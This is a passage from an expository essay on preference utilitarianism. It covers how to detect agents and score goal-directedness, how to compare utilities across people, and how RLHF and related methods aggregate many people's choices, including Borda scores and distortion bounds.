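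The choice of priors also matters. With a simplicity prior, the list of devices includes programs that can imitate any agent using a fixed number of extra bits, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can get. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises slow programs, but then everything may look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time planning takes. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal.

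### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

max_β E[ln P_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

where P_β(a) is the Boltzmann probability of action a, and the average is over what the system actually does. In their example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β also predicts 80%, for an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. Doubling the utilities changes nothing, because the best β is then half as large.

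The score is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect, and this property would help with structures like C. Suppose we score the four structures this way, allowing only values of β that are at least 0. C and D then score 0 for both u1 and u2, while B scores ln 4, or about 1.39, for u2. If we used these scores as weights, no number of Cs could outvote B. (With a negative β the system does its worst, and MacDermott and colleagues normally count that as goal-directed too.)

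However, D would also score 1.39 for the goal of getting exactly D, because the score includes no prior to penalise goals tailored to the evidence. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such goals by choosing in advance which variables a goal may concern, and leaving out the system's own actions. That choice is easy for a mouse in a maze, but for an arbitrary set of cells we would have to decide beforehand what it might care about.

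MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell towards 0 as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, but if the score were used as a moral weight, people who are easily satisfied would count for less, and a prisoner's hope for his sister's recovery would count for nothing, since he can't affect it. The researchers make no such moral claim, and they warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is none.

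Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They imagine a stone that wants cheese but can't move, so anything it does is optimal. They concede that the rule about goals a system can't affect may already cover the stone. Their objection about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse's path through a maze may fit wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese and wanting to avoid hunger equally well. Only the prior can then divide the weight among these goals, as with Nina's coach trips. The division hardly affects predictions of the next step, but it affects the mouse's welfare if somebody replaces the cheese with cream cheese.

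The problem gets worse with two mice, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. We would have to model what each mouse believes about the other to tell which, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this quickly becomes too much to compute.

### Finding one particular agent

Vanessa Kosoy needs to detect agents for a narrower purpose. Under her proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), an AI system would work out who created it and then pursue that person's goals. According to *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022), the AI first looks for programs that the universe is running. The universe is running a program if the physical world would have been different had the program given a different output. This could reduce the problem of overlap, because Ann, Ann without one atom and Ann with her suitcase might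 all count as one program.

The AI then infers which utility function U each program pursues. In Kosoy's formula, the weight of U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / (share of random policies that do at least as well by U)

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. She may want red things, or she may want exactly that sequence. Suppose the basket holds 20 items, eight of them red. Of the 116,280 ways to take four items in order, 1,680 are entirely red. The denominator therefore multiplies the weight of "red things" by about 69 and the weight of the exact sequence by 116,280. The exact sequence wins unless its description is at least 10.7 bits longer.

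This is the problem of tailored goals again, and it gets worse as the record gets longer. After enough choices, the goal of doing whatever Alice's brain would do beats any simpler goal that fits less exactly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a later measure, ADAM, which counts roughly how many of the bits in a policy's description contribute to pursuing a goal. Goals that merely reward the observed behaviour typically fail under this measure. Kosoy doesn't expect it to give a rock any definite utility function. Her conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function, apart from minor differences, turned out to be false in its original form.

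The remaining steps select one agent, the user. They start from the AI's precursors, which are all the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who pressed the start button, perhaps her cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded. The AI identifies its user by looking for a precursor whose actions affect it very quickly, or by using a rough model of what a human is. It uses only the user's behaviour from before the AI existed, so that it has no reason to change what she wants. A preference utilitarian could use the method for detecting agents, but not this selection, which ignores the cat's preferences by design. Soto says the most important requirement is that the method give common-sense answers about real, fuzzy cases. In 2023, Kosoy still described the proposal's successor as informal.

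### Degrees of moral standing

Even if one of these methods scored every system reliably, we would still have to decide what the scores mean morally. According to Oesterheld, most preference utilitarians either attribute preferences only to humans or abstract agents, without ranking them, or distinguish a few classes of moral standing, as Singer does. Tomasik, whose essays on video-game characters and fundamental physics Oesterheld cites, argues for a gradual scale. Simple goal-directed behaviour occurs almost everywhere, so preferences that matter morally may too, though most would matter very little.

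The best argument for a gradual scale is that life, personhood and sentience are hard to define sharply for a physical system. Oesterheld notes that definitions allowing degrees often refer to goal-directed behaviour anyway.

People who think that only sentient beings count can reply that nothing is good or bad for a thermostat, because it feels nothing. This reply fits classical utilitarianism better than preference utilitarianism, since Cheops's funeral satisfied his preference although he felt nothing at the time. But a preference utilitarian can require that whoever forms a preference be able to feel, even if they never feel its satisfaction. This position is consistent, and it would count Cheops while excluding rocks and, presumably, thermostats. To apply it, though, we would have to recognise sentience in a pattern of cells, which seems at least as hard as recognising a goal.

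A natural compromise is to weight each structure by the probability that it is sentient. Suppose that probability is one in a trillion for structures like C. If a ten-by-ten patch contained 10^30 of them, they would still add about 6 × 10^16 in favour of h1, while B adds at most 0.373 in favour of h2. A gradual scale has the same result if the weights of simple systems shrink more slowly than their numbers grow. A defender of the scale could accept that simple systems matter more in total than all humans and animals. Anyone who rejects that conclusion could set a threshold below which a system counts for nothing, but then two almost identical systems on either side of it would have very different moral standing.

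## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Even if we agreed on which individuals count and knew exactly what each of them wanted, we could not yet say whether Ann and Ben should honeymoon in the mountains or by the sea. Doubling Ben's utilities changes the answer from the mountains to the sea, even though his preferences stay the same.

### What Harsanyi proved

Economists often justify adding utilities with a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a fixed, finite set of people who face lotteries over outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises:

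- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for everyone together, obeys the same axioms.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall. (This is a Pareto condition.)

From these premises it follows that some set of positive weights a_i gives the overall value of every outcome x:

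W(x) = Σ_i a_i × u_i(x)

In the proof, the Pareto condition implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for every person, so overall value depends only on people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two. By the second premise, the overall value must also be the average of the two lotteries' overall values. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant, preserves averages in this way for every possible mixture.

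The theorem rules out many other ways of combining utilities, such as always choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person. But its premises hold for any positive weights. Ann's original utilities are 1 for the mountains and 0.7 for the sea, and Ben's are 0.8 and 1. The mountains are therefore better if Ben's weight is less than 1.5 times Ann's, and the sea is better if it is more. Greaves's version of the theorem has no explicit weights, but only because it lets us first multiply each person's utility function by a suitable constant. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

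Harsanyi had a second argument, about an impartial observer who is equally likely to turn out to be anyone in society, and it also leads to a sum of utilities. But to choose, the observer has to compare being Ann in the mountains with being Ben by the sea, so the argument assumes the comparison we were looking for.

The premises are open to dispute too. Suppose that Ann and Ben both need the only available kidney and would benefit equally. In a weighted sum with equal weights, a coin toss scores no higher than giving the kidney to Ann. Many people would find the toss fairer, so they would have to reject the second premise.

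### Is it a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's formula might not add up well-being, and John Weymark later made the objection formal. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann's choices give her utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for home, the sea and the mountains, but her well-being in these places is 0, 0.49 and 1. Both scales rank the places in the same order. Her utility is the square root of her well-being, so Harsanyi's formula adds square roots of well-being. An extra unit of well-being then counts for less the better off a person already is, as prioritarians believe and utilitarians don't.

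Harsanyi thought that anyone who maximised a sum of these utilities but refused to call them welfare was only disguising their utilitarianism. Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but was right not to be troubled by it, because before decision theory, words like "well-being" were too imprecise to settle whether the sea was worth 0.49 or 0.7 to Ann. Harsanyi proposed one way to make the word precise and then showed what followed. The remaining dispute, which she calls "a semantic storm in a teacup", is about what the word meant.

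Others have tried to answer the objection with more mathematics. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can be read as utilitarian. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't accept their defence of Harsanyi.

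The objection seems less damaging to a preference utilitarian than to a hedonist. A preference utilitarian needs to know how strongly Ann wants the mountains, and the risks she would take to get there are good evidence of that. The missing weights are a problem for both.

### Strong wants and steady choices

One might hope that inference would supply the weights, since a Boltzmann-rational person reveals more than a ranking. Felix and Grace are about to share an office. In their old offices, Felix set the heating to warm on 90% of days, and Grace set hers to cool on 70% of days. Under the Boltzmann model, a person who picks the better of two options with probability p has

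β × (difference in utility) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives 2.20 for Felix and 0.85 for Grace. If β is 1 for both, Felix would gain more from a warm office than Grace would lose, and the office should be warm. But if Felix's β is 4 and Grace's is 0.5, the differences in utility are 0.55 for him and 1.69 for her, and the office should be cool. Any record of their choices is equally probable under both hypotheses, so watching them for longer can't show which one is right.

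Fixing one β for everyone therefore gives consistent choosers larger utilities than erratic ones. People who are tired, distracted or new to a decision count for less, even if they care just as much, and someone who never makes a mistake would be assigned an infinite difference in utility. The practice is still common. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes the same amount of noise for all users of a language model. Fitting one utility function to such users' pooled choices, however, distorts the result in the opposite direction, by giving too little weight to the most confident users.

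We could treat each β as unknown and put a prior on it, but then only the priors would determine how each person's product splits into β and the difference in utility. Suppose the logarithms of these two factors have independent bell-shaped priors, both centred on 0 and equally wide. The best guess then makes the two factors equal, so the differences in utility are √2.20 = 1.48 for Felix and √0.85 = 0.92 for Grace. With a wider prior on β, these guesses would be closer together, because we would attribute more of the contrast to Felix's steadiness.

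We also can't easily measure β on its own. We might pay Felix and Grace a euro for each correct answer in a simple test and count their errors. But under the same model, we could infer only β times the utility of a euro from their errors, so we couldn't compare their βs unless a euro were worth the same to both.

There is still a case for fixing β. At β = 1, one unit of utility is the difference that leads a person to pick the better option 73% of the time, so the rule treats equally detectable differences as equally important. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a related method based on Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness. Ng's unit suits hedonism better than preference utilitarianism, because people can have preferences about things they will never perceive, as Cheops did about his funeral. Under either method, someone who can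 tell forty wines apart may get more weight in decisions about dinner than someone who can tell only two apart.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities by a fixed rule. Oesterheld mentions utilities between 0 and 1 partly because they allow this. The bound isn't enough, since u and half of u represent the same preferences and both stay within it. We also have to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets exactly 0 and their best exactly 1.

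Sen doubted that this rule was especially fair, since one could just as well give each person's worst option 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead propose giving everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They test such rules against a principle of "equal say", under which nobody should have more influence merely because of the shape of their preferences.

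Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose one of four options, and their utilities already run from 0 to 1. Ann's utilities have a variance of 0.182 and Bob's have a variance of 0.25. To make both variances 1, we divide Ann's utilities by √0.182 ≈ 0.427 and Bob's by √0.25 = 0.5.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2.35** |
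| Y | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 2.12 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Range scaling picks Y and variance scaling picks X. Ann cares about almost nothing except X, while Bob is happy with half the options. Variance scaling gives Ann's preference for X more weight because she has so little at stake in the other options. Sen's alternative also picks X, by 0.95 to 0.55.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's alternative because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. It gives someone with one wonderful option and three bad ones, (1, 0, 0, 0), a gap of 1 between best and worst, but gives someone with one terrible option and three good ones, (1, 1, 1, 0), a gap of only a third. Variance scaling gives both people the same gap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also formalize equal say in two ways and derive variance scaling from both under reasonable assumptions, while range scaling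 follows from only one.

Still, equal variance can produce results that many people would not call equal. If Ann liked only one of a thousand options and Bob liked half of them, her gain from getting her option would count about 16 times as much as his gain from getting one of his. Defenders of equal variance can answer that Ann is indifferent among the other 999.

The totals also depend on options that nobody wants. W is at the bottom of both people's rankings, but if we remove it and rescale, Y beats X under variance scaling by 2.23 to 2.17. Bob can also exploit the rule by lying. If he pretends to dislike Z, his reported utilities become (0, 1, 0, 0), their variance falls, and Y beats X by 2.43 to 2.35. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that any rescaling rule that respects the Pareto condition depends on irrelevant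 options and is vulnerable to lying, unless one party dictates the result. The essay says of their joint search for a principled rule that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Another drawback of rescaling within each menu is that the recommendations can form a cycle. For example, Ann ranks three options A, B, C; Bob ranks them B, C, A; and Grace ranks them C, A, B. When only two options are available, range scaling gives each person one unit for the option they prefer, so the rule becomes a majority vote. It recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical rule of this kind can produce such cycles.

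They prefer to rescale once, over all the options a person might ever face. This also lets Ann care more about an operation than about the colour of the waiting room. But computing a variance over all possible options requires a probability for each, and they suggest using the decision-maker's prior beliefs. For Oesterheld, the options are whole histories of the world, so we would need a probability distribution over histories, and two people with different distributions would disagree about how to weight Ann and Bob.

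### A unit that everyone shares

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, open with a remark that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made in 1957: there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find out how their units of utility are related. Caradonna and Raines propose one. It is a family of changes to the world, written φ_t, where φ_t(x) is the state x with t units of some good added. The good can be as ordinary as bread or as abstract as a shift in probabilities. It is a unit for the utility function u if

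u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t for every state x and every feasible t

Caradonna and Raines call a set of utility functions comparable if one such good is a unit for all of them. The functions u and 2u can't share a unit, because a change that adds 1 to u adds 2 to 2u. So once we choose a unit, each person's utility function is fixed except for an added constant, which doesn't affect the choice between options for a fixed group. They prove that a planner who uses only comparisons of this kind, otherwise accepts Kenneth Arrow's conditions on collective choice, and treats everyone alike must rank outcomes by the sum of the utilities.

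The sum then needs no further weights, but we have to choose the unit. Replacing W with Y is better for both Ann and Bob. If we count that improvement as one unit for each of them, Ann's utilities become (20, 1, 0, 0) and Bob's stay at (0, 1, 1, 0), so X wins by 20 to 2. Replacing W with an even chance of X or Z is also better for both. If we count that improvement as one unit instead, X gets 2 and Y gets 2.1, so Y wins. Both units are equally valid under the definition.

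Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known rules differ only in this choice of unit. If the unit is a shift of probability between outcomes, the result is one of Harsanyi's weighted sums, and the direction of the shift determines the weights. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, a shift from worst to best gives range scaling. A unit that multiplies the chance of escaping the worst outcome by a fixed factor gives the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains over that outcome instead of adding them. For Ann and Bob, the lottery that the Nash rule ranks highest has a 47% chance of X and a 53% chance of Y. Harsanyi's formula can't rank such a lottery above both of its outcomes, so the Nash rule may appeal to people who wanted to toss a coin for the kidney.

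If a population is sufficiently varied and its members have expected-utility preferences, the only possible units are these two kinds and their combinations. This partly answers Sen, because most other ways of stretching Ann's and Ben's utilities would leave them without a common unit. However, Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable utilities measure what anyone feels.

Money does not provide the common unit needed to put different people's utilities on one scale, but a proportional increase in everything a household consumes does. The choice between these measures can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose three households, with incomes of 1, 1 and 2, have different tastes for two goods, and a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. One common method measures a household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as it is. By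 this measure, the losses add up to 1.55 for the tax on the first good and 1.31 for the tax on the second, so the second tax ranks higher. Measured by proportional increases in consumption, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so the first tax is better.

A common unit has to be something good for everyone, so none exists if two people want exactly opposite things. A couple choosing a honeymoon will usually find something they would both welcome. But Oesterheld's formula sums over all utility functions, so for every u it also includes the opposite, 1 − u, and no change to the world can raise both.

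### The same problem inside one person

The lack of a common scale affects Oesterheld's formula in two places. To add the welfare of different structures, we need to know how Ann's utilities compare with Bob's. The welfare of a single structure is itself a weighted sum over all the goals it might have, so we also need to know how utilities under those different goals compare.

The choice of scale can also change which outcome is best for a single person. Suppose the table above describes one person instead of two, and each column has a posterior probability of 50%. All the totals halve, but Y is still best under range scaling and X under variance scaling. In the earlier example with four structures, C had a welfare of 0.171 in h1 and 0.114 in h2. If we double the numbers in u2, which doesn't change which choices best serve that goal, C's welfare in h2 rises to 0.229 and h2 becomes the better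 history for C.

This second problem also arises in debates about moral uncertainty, where someone unsure which moral theory is true weights each theory's verdict by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that permits lying only for a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives. If both theories value a life equally, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of lives. A goal with a tiny posterior probability could dominate a person's welfare in the same way, which is another reason to bound utilities.

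Oesterheld says he chooses to ignore the problem, or to hope that using the same procedure for everyone is fair enough. But fixing one β for Felix and Grace also applied the same procedure to both, and it produced a bias. The Boltzmann version of his likelihood has a similar one. Suppose that only two structures can occupy a space, and that the chooser's utility function u assigns 1 to one and 0 to the other. At β = 1, the better structure has a likelihood of 0.73 under u and 0.62 under half of u, so observing it shifts weight towards u. The worse structure has likelihoods of 0.27 and 0.38, so observing it shifts weight towards half of u. A structure that serves its goal well therefore gets larger utilities, whether or not it cares more.

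Rescaling every candidate goal to the same variance would remove that bias. It would leave constant functions unchanged, since they have no variance, but it would magnify nearly constant ones. Equal weight seems fair between Ann and Bob, but the formula includes every structure in the world. If a thermostat's only plausible goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, that goal would get as much weight as everything Ann wants.

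### Wants about other people

So far the only question has been how much weight each person gets, but people also have wants about each other. Write r_i for what person i gets for themselves, and λ_i for how much they care about the others in a group of n. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model the reward that drives i's behaviour as

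R_i = r_i + λ_i / (n − 1) × Σ_k r_k

where the sum runs over the other members. A selfish person has λ = 0, an altruist has a positive λ and a spiteful person a negative one. If we add up R_i over the whole group, each person's own reward gets a weight of 1 plus the average λ of everybody else.

If people can care about some neighbours more than others, the utility of a popular man whose neighbours have an average λ of 0.5 towards him counts one and a half times. The utility of a man whose neighbours average −1 doesn't count, and at −1.5 it counts negatively, so a preference utilitarian would have a reason to make him worse off. If everyone in the group has a λ of −1, the total is 0 whatever happens to them.

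Hare expected a victim's suffering to outweigh other people's sadistic desires, but it won't if there are enough spectators. If a hundred people each gain 0.2 units from watching, their total gain of 20 exceeds a victim's loss of 10. Harsanyi avoids this problem by excluding preferences based on malice, envy or sadism. He argued that utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

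This exclusion makes the total less cruel but not impartial, because the popular man still counts one and a half times. The economist Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore both altruism and malice towards others when they don't affect the person's own happiness. A mother's grief would still count, but her wish for her son's success would not be added to his own.

Ng's symmetry creates a problem for anyone who starts from preferences. Suppose Helen can give up 5 units of her own reward so that her son gains 4, and she counts each unit he gains as 1.5 of her own. She prefers to make the sacrifice, since −5 + 6 = 1, and he prefers to receive it. But a total that counts only their own rewards falls by 1, so it ranks the change as worse even though both of them want it. This violates the Pareto condition on their actual preferences. Harsanyi's theorem would then apply only to the preferences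 that remain once concern for others is excluded.

It is also hard to tell from a utility function which preferences to exclude. Someone who hopes that Otto won't get a job may hate him or may have applied for it herself. Either way, she ranks the outcomes for Otto the same, and Oesterheld's utility functions only assign numbers to histories, without recording motives.

Behaviour can sometimes show whether people act for their own enjoyment or out of concern for others. Suppose that a cook always passes the onions to her colleague. She may enjoy handing things over, or she may want the colleague's dish to succeed. If we watch her with a second colleague who has no use for onions, we can probably tell which it is. More generally, Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if we observe each agent's exact policy in two different groups, and changing groups alters the agent's situation enough, we can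 recover every λ exactly and every agent's own rewards up to a constant. For agents who work in pairs, three agents and three pairings can be enough.

Their Bayesian method first infers which policies could have produced the observed behaviour. It then favours rewards under which those policies are close to a Boltzmann response to the other agents' behaviour. They tested it on random games with 512 states, played by three agents at a time from a pool of four. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in λ was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group.

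The second test was a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. All three were mildly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Observing all the pairings instead of one reduced the error in λ from 0.076 to 0.008 and the error in the chefs' own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with any chosen λ. Its effect on the chefs almost matched that of a partner given the true rewards, although no chef had behaved altruistically. With an earlier method that used only one pairing, increasing the partner's altruism didn't make the chefs better off and sometimes made them worse off.

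With such estimates, we could set negative values of λ to 0, as Harsanyi's exclusion suggests, or ignore λ altogether, as Ng's argument does. But every agent in these tests was a program that behaved much as the model assumes. Unlike Helen and her son, the agents also knew each other's rewards and cared equally about everyone they worked with.

The method also assumes a common scale, which it might otherwise have helped to find. Villin and Dimitrakakis allow the consistency parameter β to be unknown but assume that all agents share it. If Helen's son is twice as consistent as she is, the method will double his rewards relative to hers and therefore estimate that she cares about him half as much as she actually does.

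## Estimating average utility from many people's choices

Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the wants of three or four simulated agents at a time. Developers of language models use the choices of thousands of real people, which is probably the largest practical attempt to find out what a population wants. Their main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Oesterheld's formula estimates each individual's utilities and then adds them up, while RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits a single function to them. The two methods can lead to different recommendations when people disagree.

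### From comparisons to a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual pipeline. People see a prompt and two responses, and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each response a number r, so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

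This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into r. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(τ × r), where a larger τ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose 80% of users prefer response x to response y by 0.2 units of utility, 20% prefer y by 0.9, and everyone chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5. The majority picks x 73% of the time and the minority picks it 1% of the time, so x wins about 59% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.01). But y's average utility is higher by 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.02. The fitted reward is 0.35 higher for x than for y. With τ = 10, a model that used to produce the two responses equally often would now produce x 97% of the time.

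A better analysis of the same data wouldn't help. If everyone preferred x by 0.07, x would also win 59% of comparisons, and in that population x really would be better on average. As long as each person answers only once and anonymously, we can't tell the two populations apart.

The information is lost because choice probability is not a linear function of utility. Within the majority, a preference of 0.2 for x puts its win rate 23 percentage points above an even split. Within the minority, a preference 4.5 times as strong against x puts its win rate only 49 points below, because a probability can't fall below 0. If win rates rose linearly with the difference in utility, the average win rate would reveal the average difference exactly.

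In an example from Aouad and colleagues, β = 1, 70% of people prefer one response by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer its rival by M units. However large M is, the first response wins more than 51% of comparisons. They also prove that, if the differences between responses follow a bell-shaped distribution, the fitted utility function points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's own utility functions. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p). Someone who picks their preferred response 73% of the time gets a weight of about 0.20, and someone who picks it 99% of the time gets about 0.01.

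### A voting rule from the 18th century

With more than two responses, RLHF ranks them by a voting rule associated with Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random other candidate. Halpern and colleagues prove the connection for an ideal case, in which the developer knows every win rate and can give each response any reward. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its actual one:

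Borda(y) = average over candidates z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others after them, but they all assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later restated it for RLHF, where that assumption is false because people disagree.

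Borda scores depend on which candidates are in the comparison. Suppose people prefer A to B 65% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 85% of the time. A's average win rate is 62.5% and B's is 60%, so A gets the higher reward. If we add a paraphrase of C that people treat exactly like C, A's average becomes 61.7% and B's becomes 68.3%, so B overtakes A although no one's preferences have changed. This problem arises in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar. Oesterheld's sum over overlapping structures has much the same difficulty.

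Real reward models are also limited because the same parameters determine the rewards of all responses. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that, as a result, a reward model linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even if everyone prefers the second. This violates the Pareto condition, from which Harsanyi derived his weighted sum.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how badly such methods can do. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Boltzmann rule with the same β. They then define the distortion of a method as the largest possible value, over all populations, of

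(highest average utility any allowed policy achieves) / (average utility of the policy the method selects)

with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility. In the example with x and y, if each group assigns 0 to the response it likes less, the averages are 0.16 and 0.18. Choosing x then gives a ratio of only 1.125.

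Other populations are much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is close to β/2 when β is large, and 2.53 when β = 5. The proof uses a population that we can reconstruct for β = 5. About 2.5% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others 0.01. Across this population, each response in any pair is chosen about half the time, so no method can do better than guess which response is special, even though the special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and every other response has about 0.010.

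The bound is the choice curve's slope at zero, where the majority's tiny preferences lie, divided by its average slope from zero up to 1, where the minority's strong preference lies. At β = 1 the curve is nearly straight over this range, and the bound is only 1.08. So when people choose more consistently (higher β), it is easier to learn what one person prefers but can be harder to learn what is best on average.

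If people answer several comparisons each, a method could in principle use the pattern of each person's answers to find the special response. The bound still applies to methods, including RLHF, that rarely select a response that loses to every other response.

Nash learning from human feedback attains the bound exactly. It treats training as a game in which two policies compete to produce the response people prefer, and it uses no reward scores. The policy it selects wins at least half the time on average against every other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Two policies that split people evenly can differ in average utility by at most the ratio of the two slopes, so the selected policy falls short of the highest average utility by no more than that ratio. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Nash learning mixes the three responses.

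| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 for large β | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant of RLHF that trains the language model without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

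RLHF does so much worse under a closeness constraint because its rewards fit the most common comparisons best. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and c appears in comparisons 200 times as often as either of the others. Let 97% of people have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for a, b and c, and 3% have utilities of 0, 1 and 0. At β = 5, b beats c in 3.6% of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2%, so b gets a higher reward than a. This would be harmless if the model could learn to produce c. But if the original model almost never produces c, the constraint stops it from learning to, and training can only shift probability between a and b. It shifts probability from a, which has an average utility of 0.19, to b, which has 0.03, even though people would choose a over b 71% of the time.

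The distortion has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked language models more often.

For some voting rules, the number of options matters too. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a lower bound of β × ln(m) / 6 for the PluralityVeto rule with m options, whereas the bounds for RLHF and Nash learning without a closeness constraint don't depend on m.

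Nash learning limits the worst case, but it doesn't recover average utility. In the example with x and y, it would select x, just as RLHF does, because x wins 59% of comparisons. To select y, a method needs a further assumption about people or a different kind of data.

### Assuming symmetry

The sign estimator, which Aouad and colleagues proposed in October 2025, adds the assumption that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, somebody else likes it less by the same amount. In that case, x wins more than half of its comparisons with y exactly when x has the higher average utility. The estimator therefore chooses the utility function that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible, regardless of how confidently it predicts each one. RLHF remains biased even under symmetry, because it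 fits the win rates themselves.

Aouad and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the true average. The angle between the estimated utility function and the true average was 63° with RLHF and 41° with the sign estimator. RLHF's estimate disagreed with the true average about which response was better in about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the estimator tolerates some violations. It also beat a method that tracked who had given each answer and sorted people into groups.

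But an intense minority facing a lukewarm majority violates symmetry, and in the example with x and y the estimator would choose x. As for scale, the estimator assumes the same β for everybody and recovers only the direction of the average utility function, not its size.

### Asking the same person again

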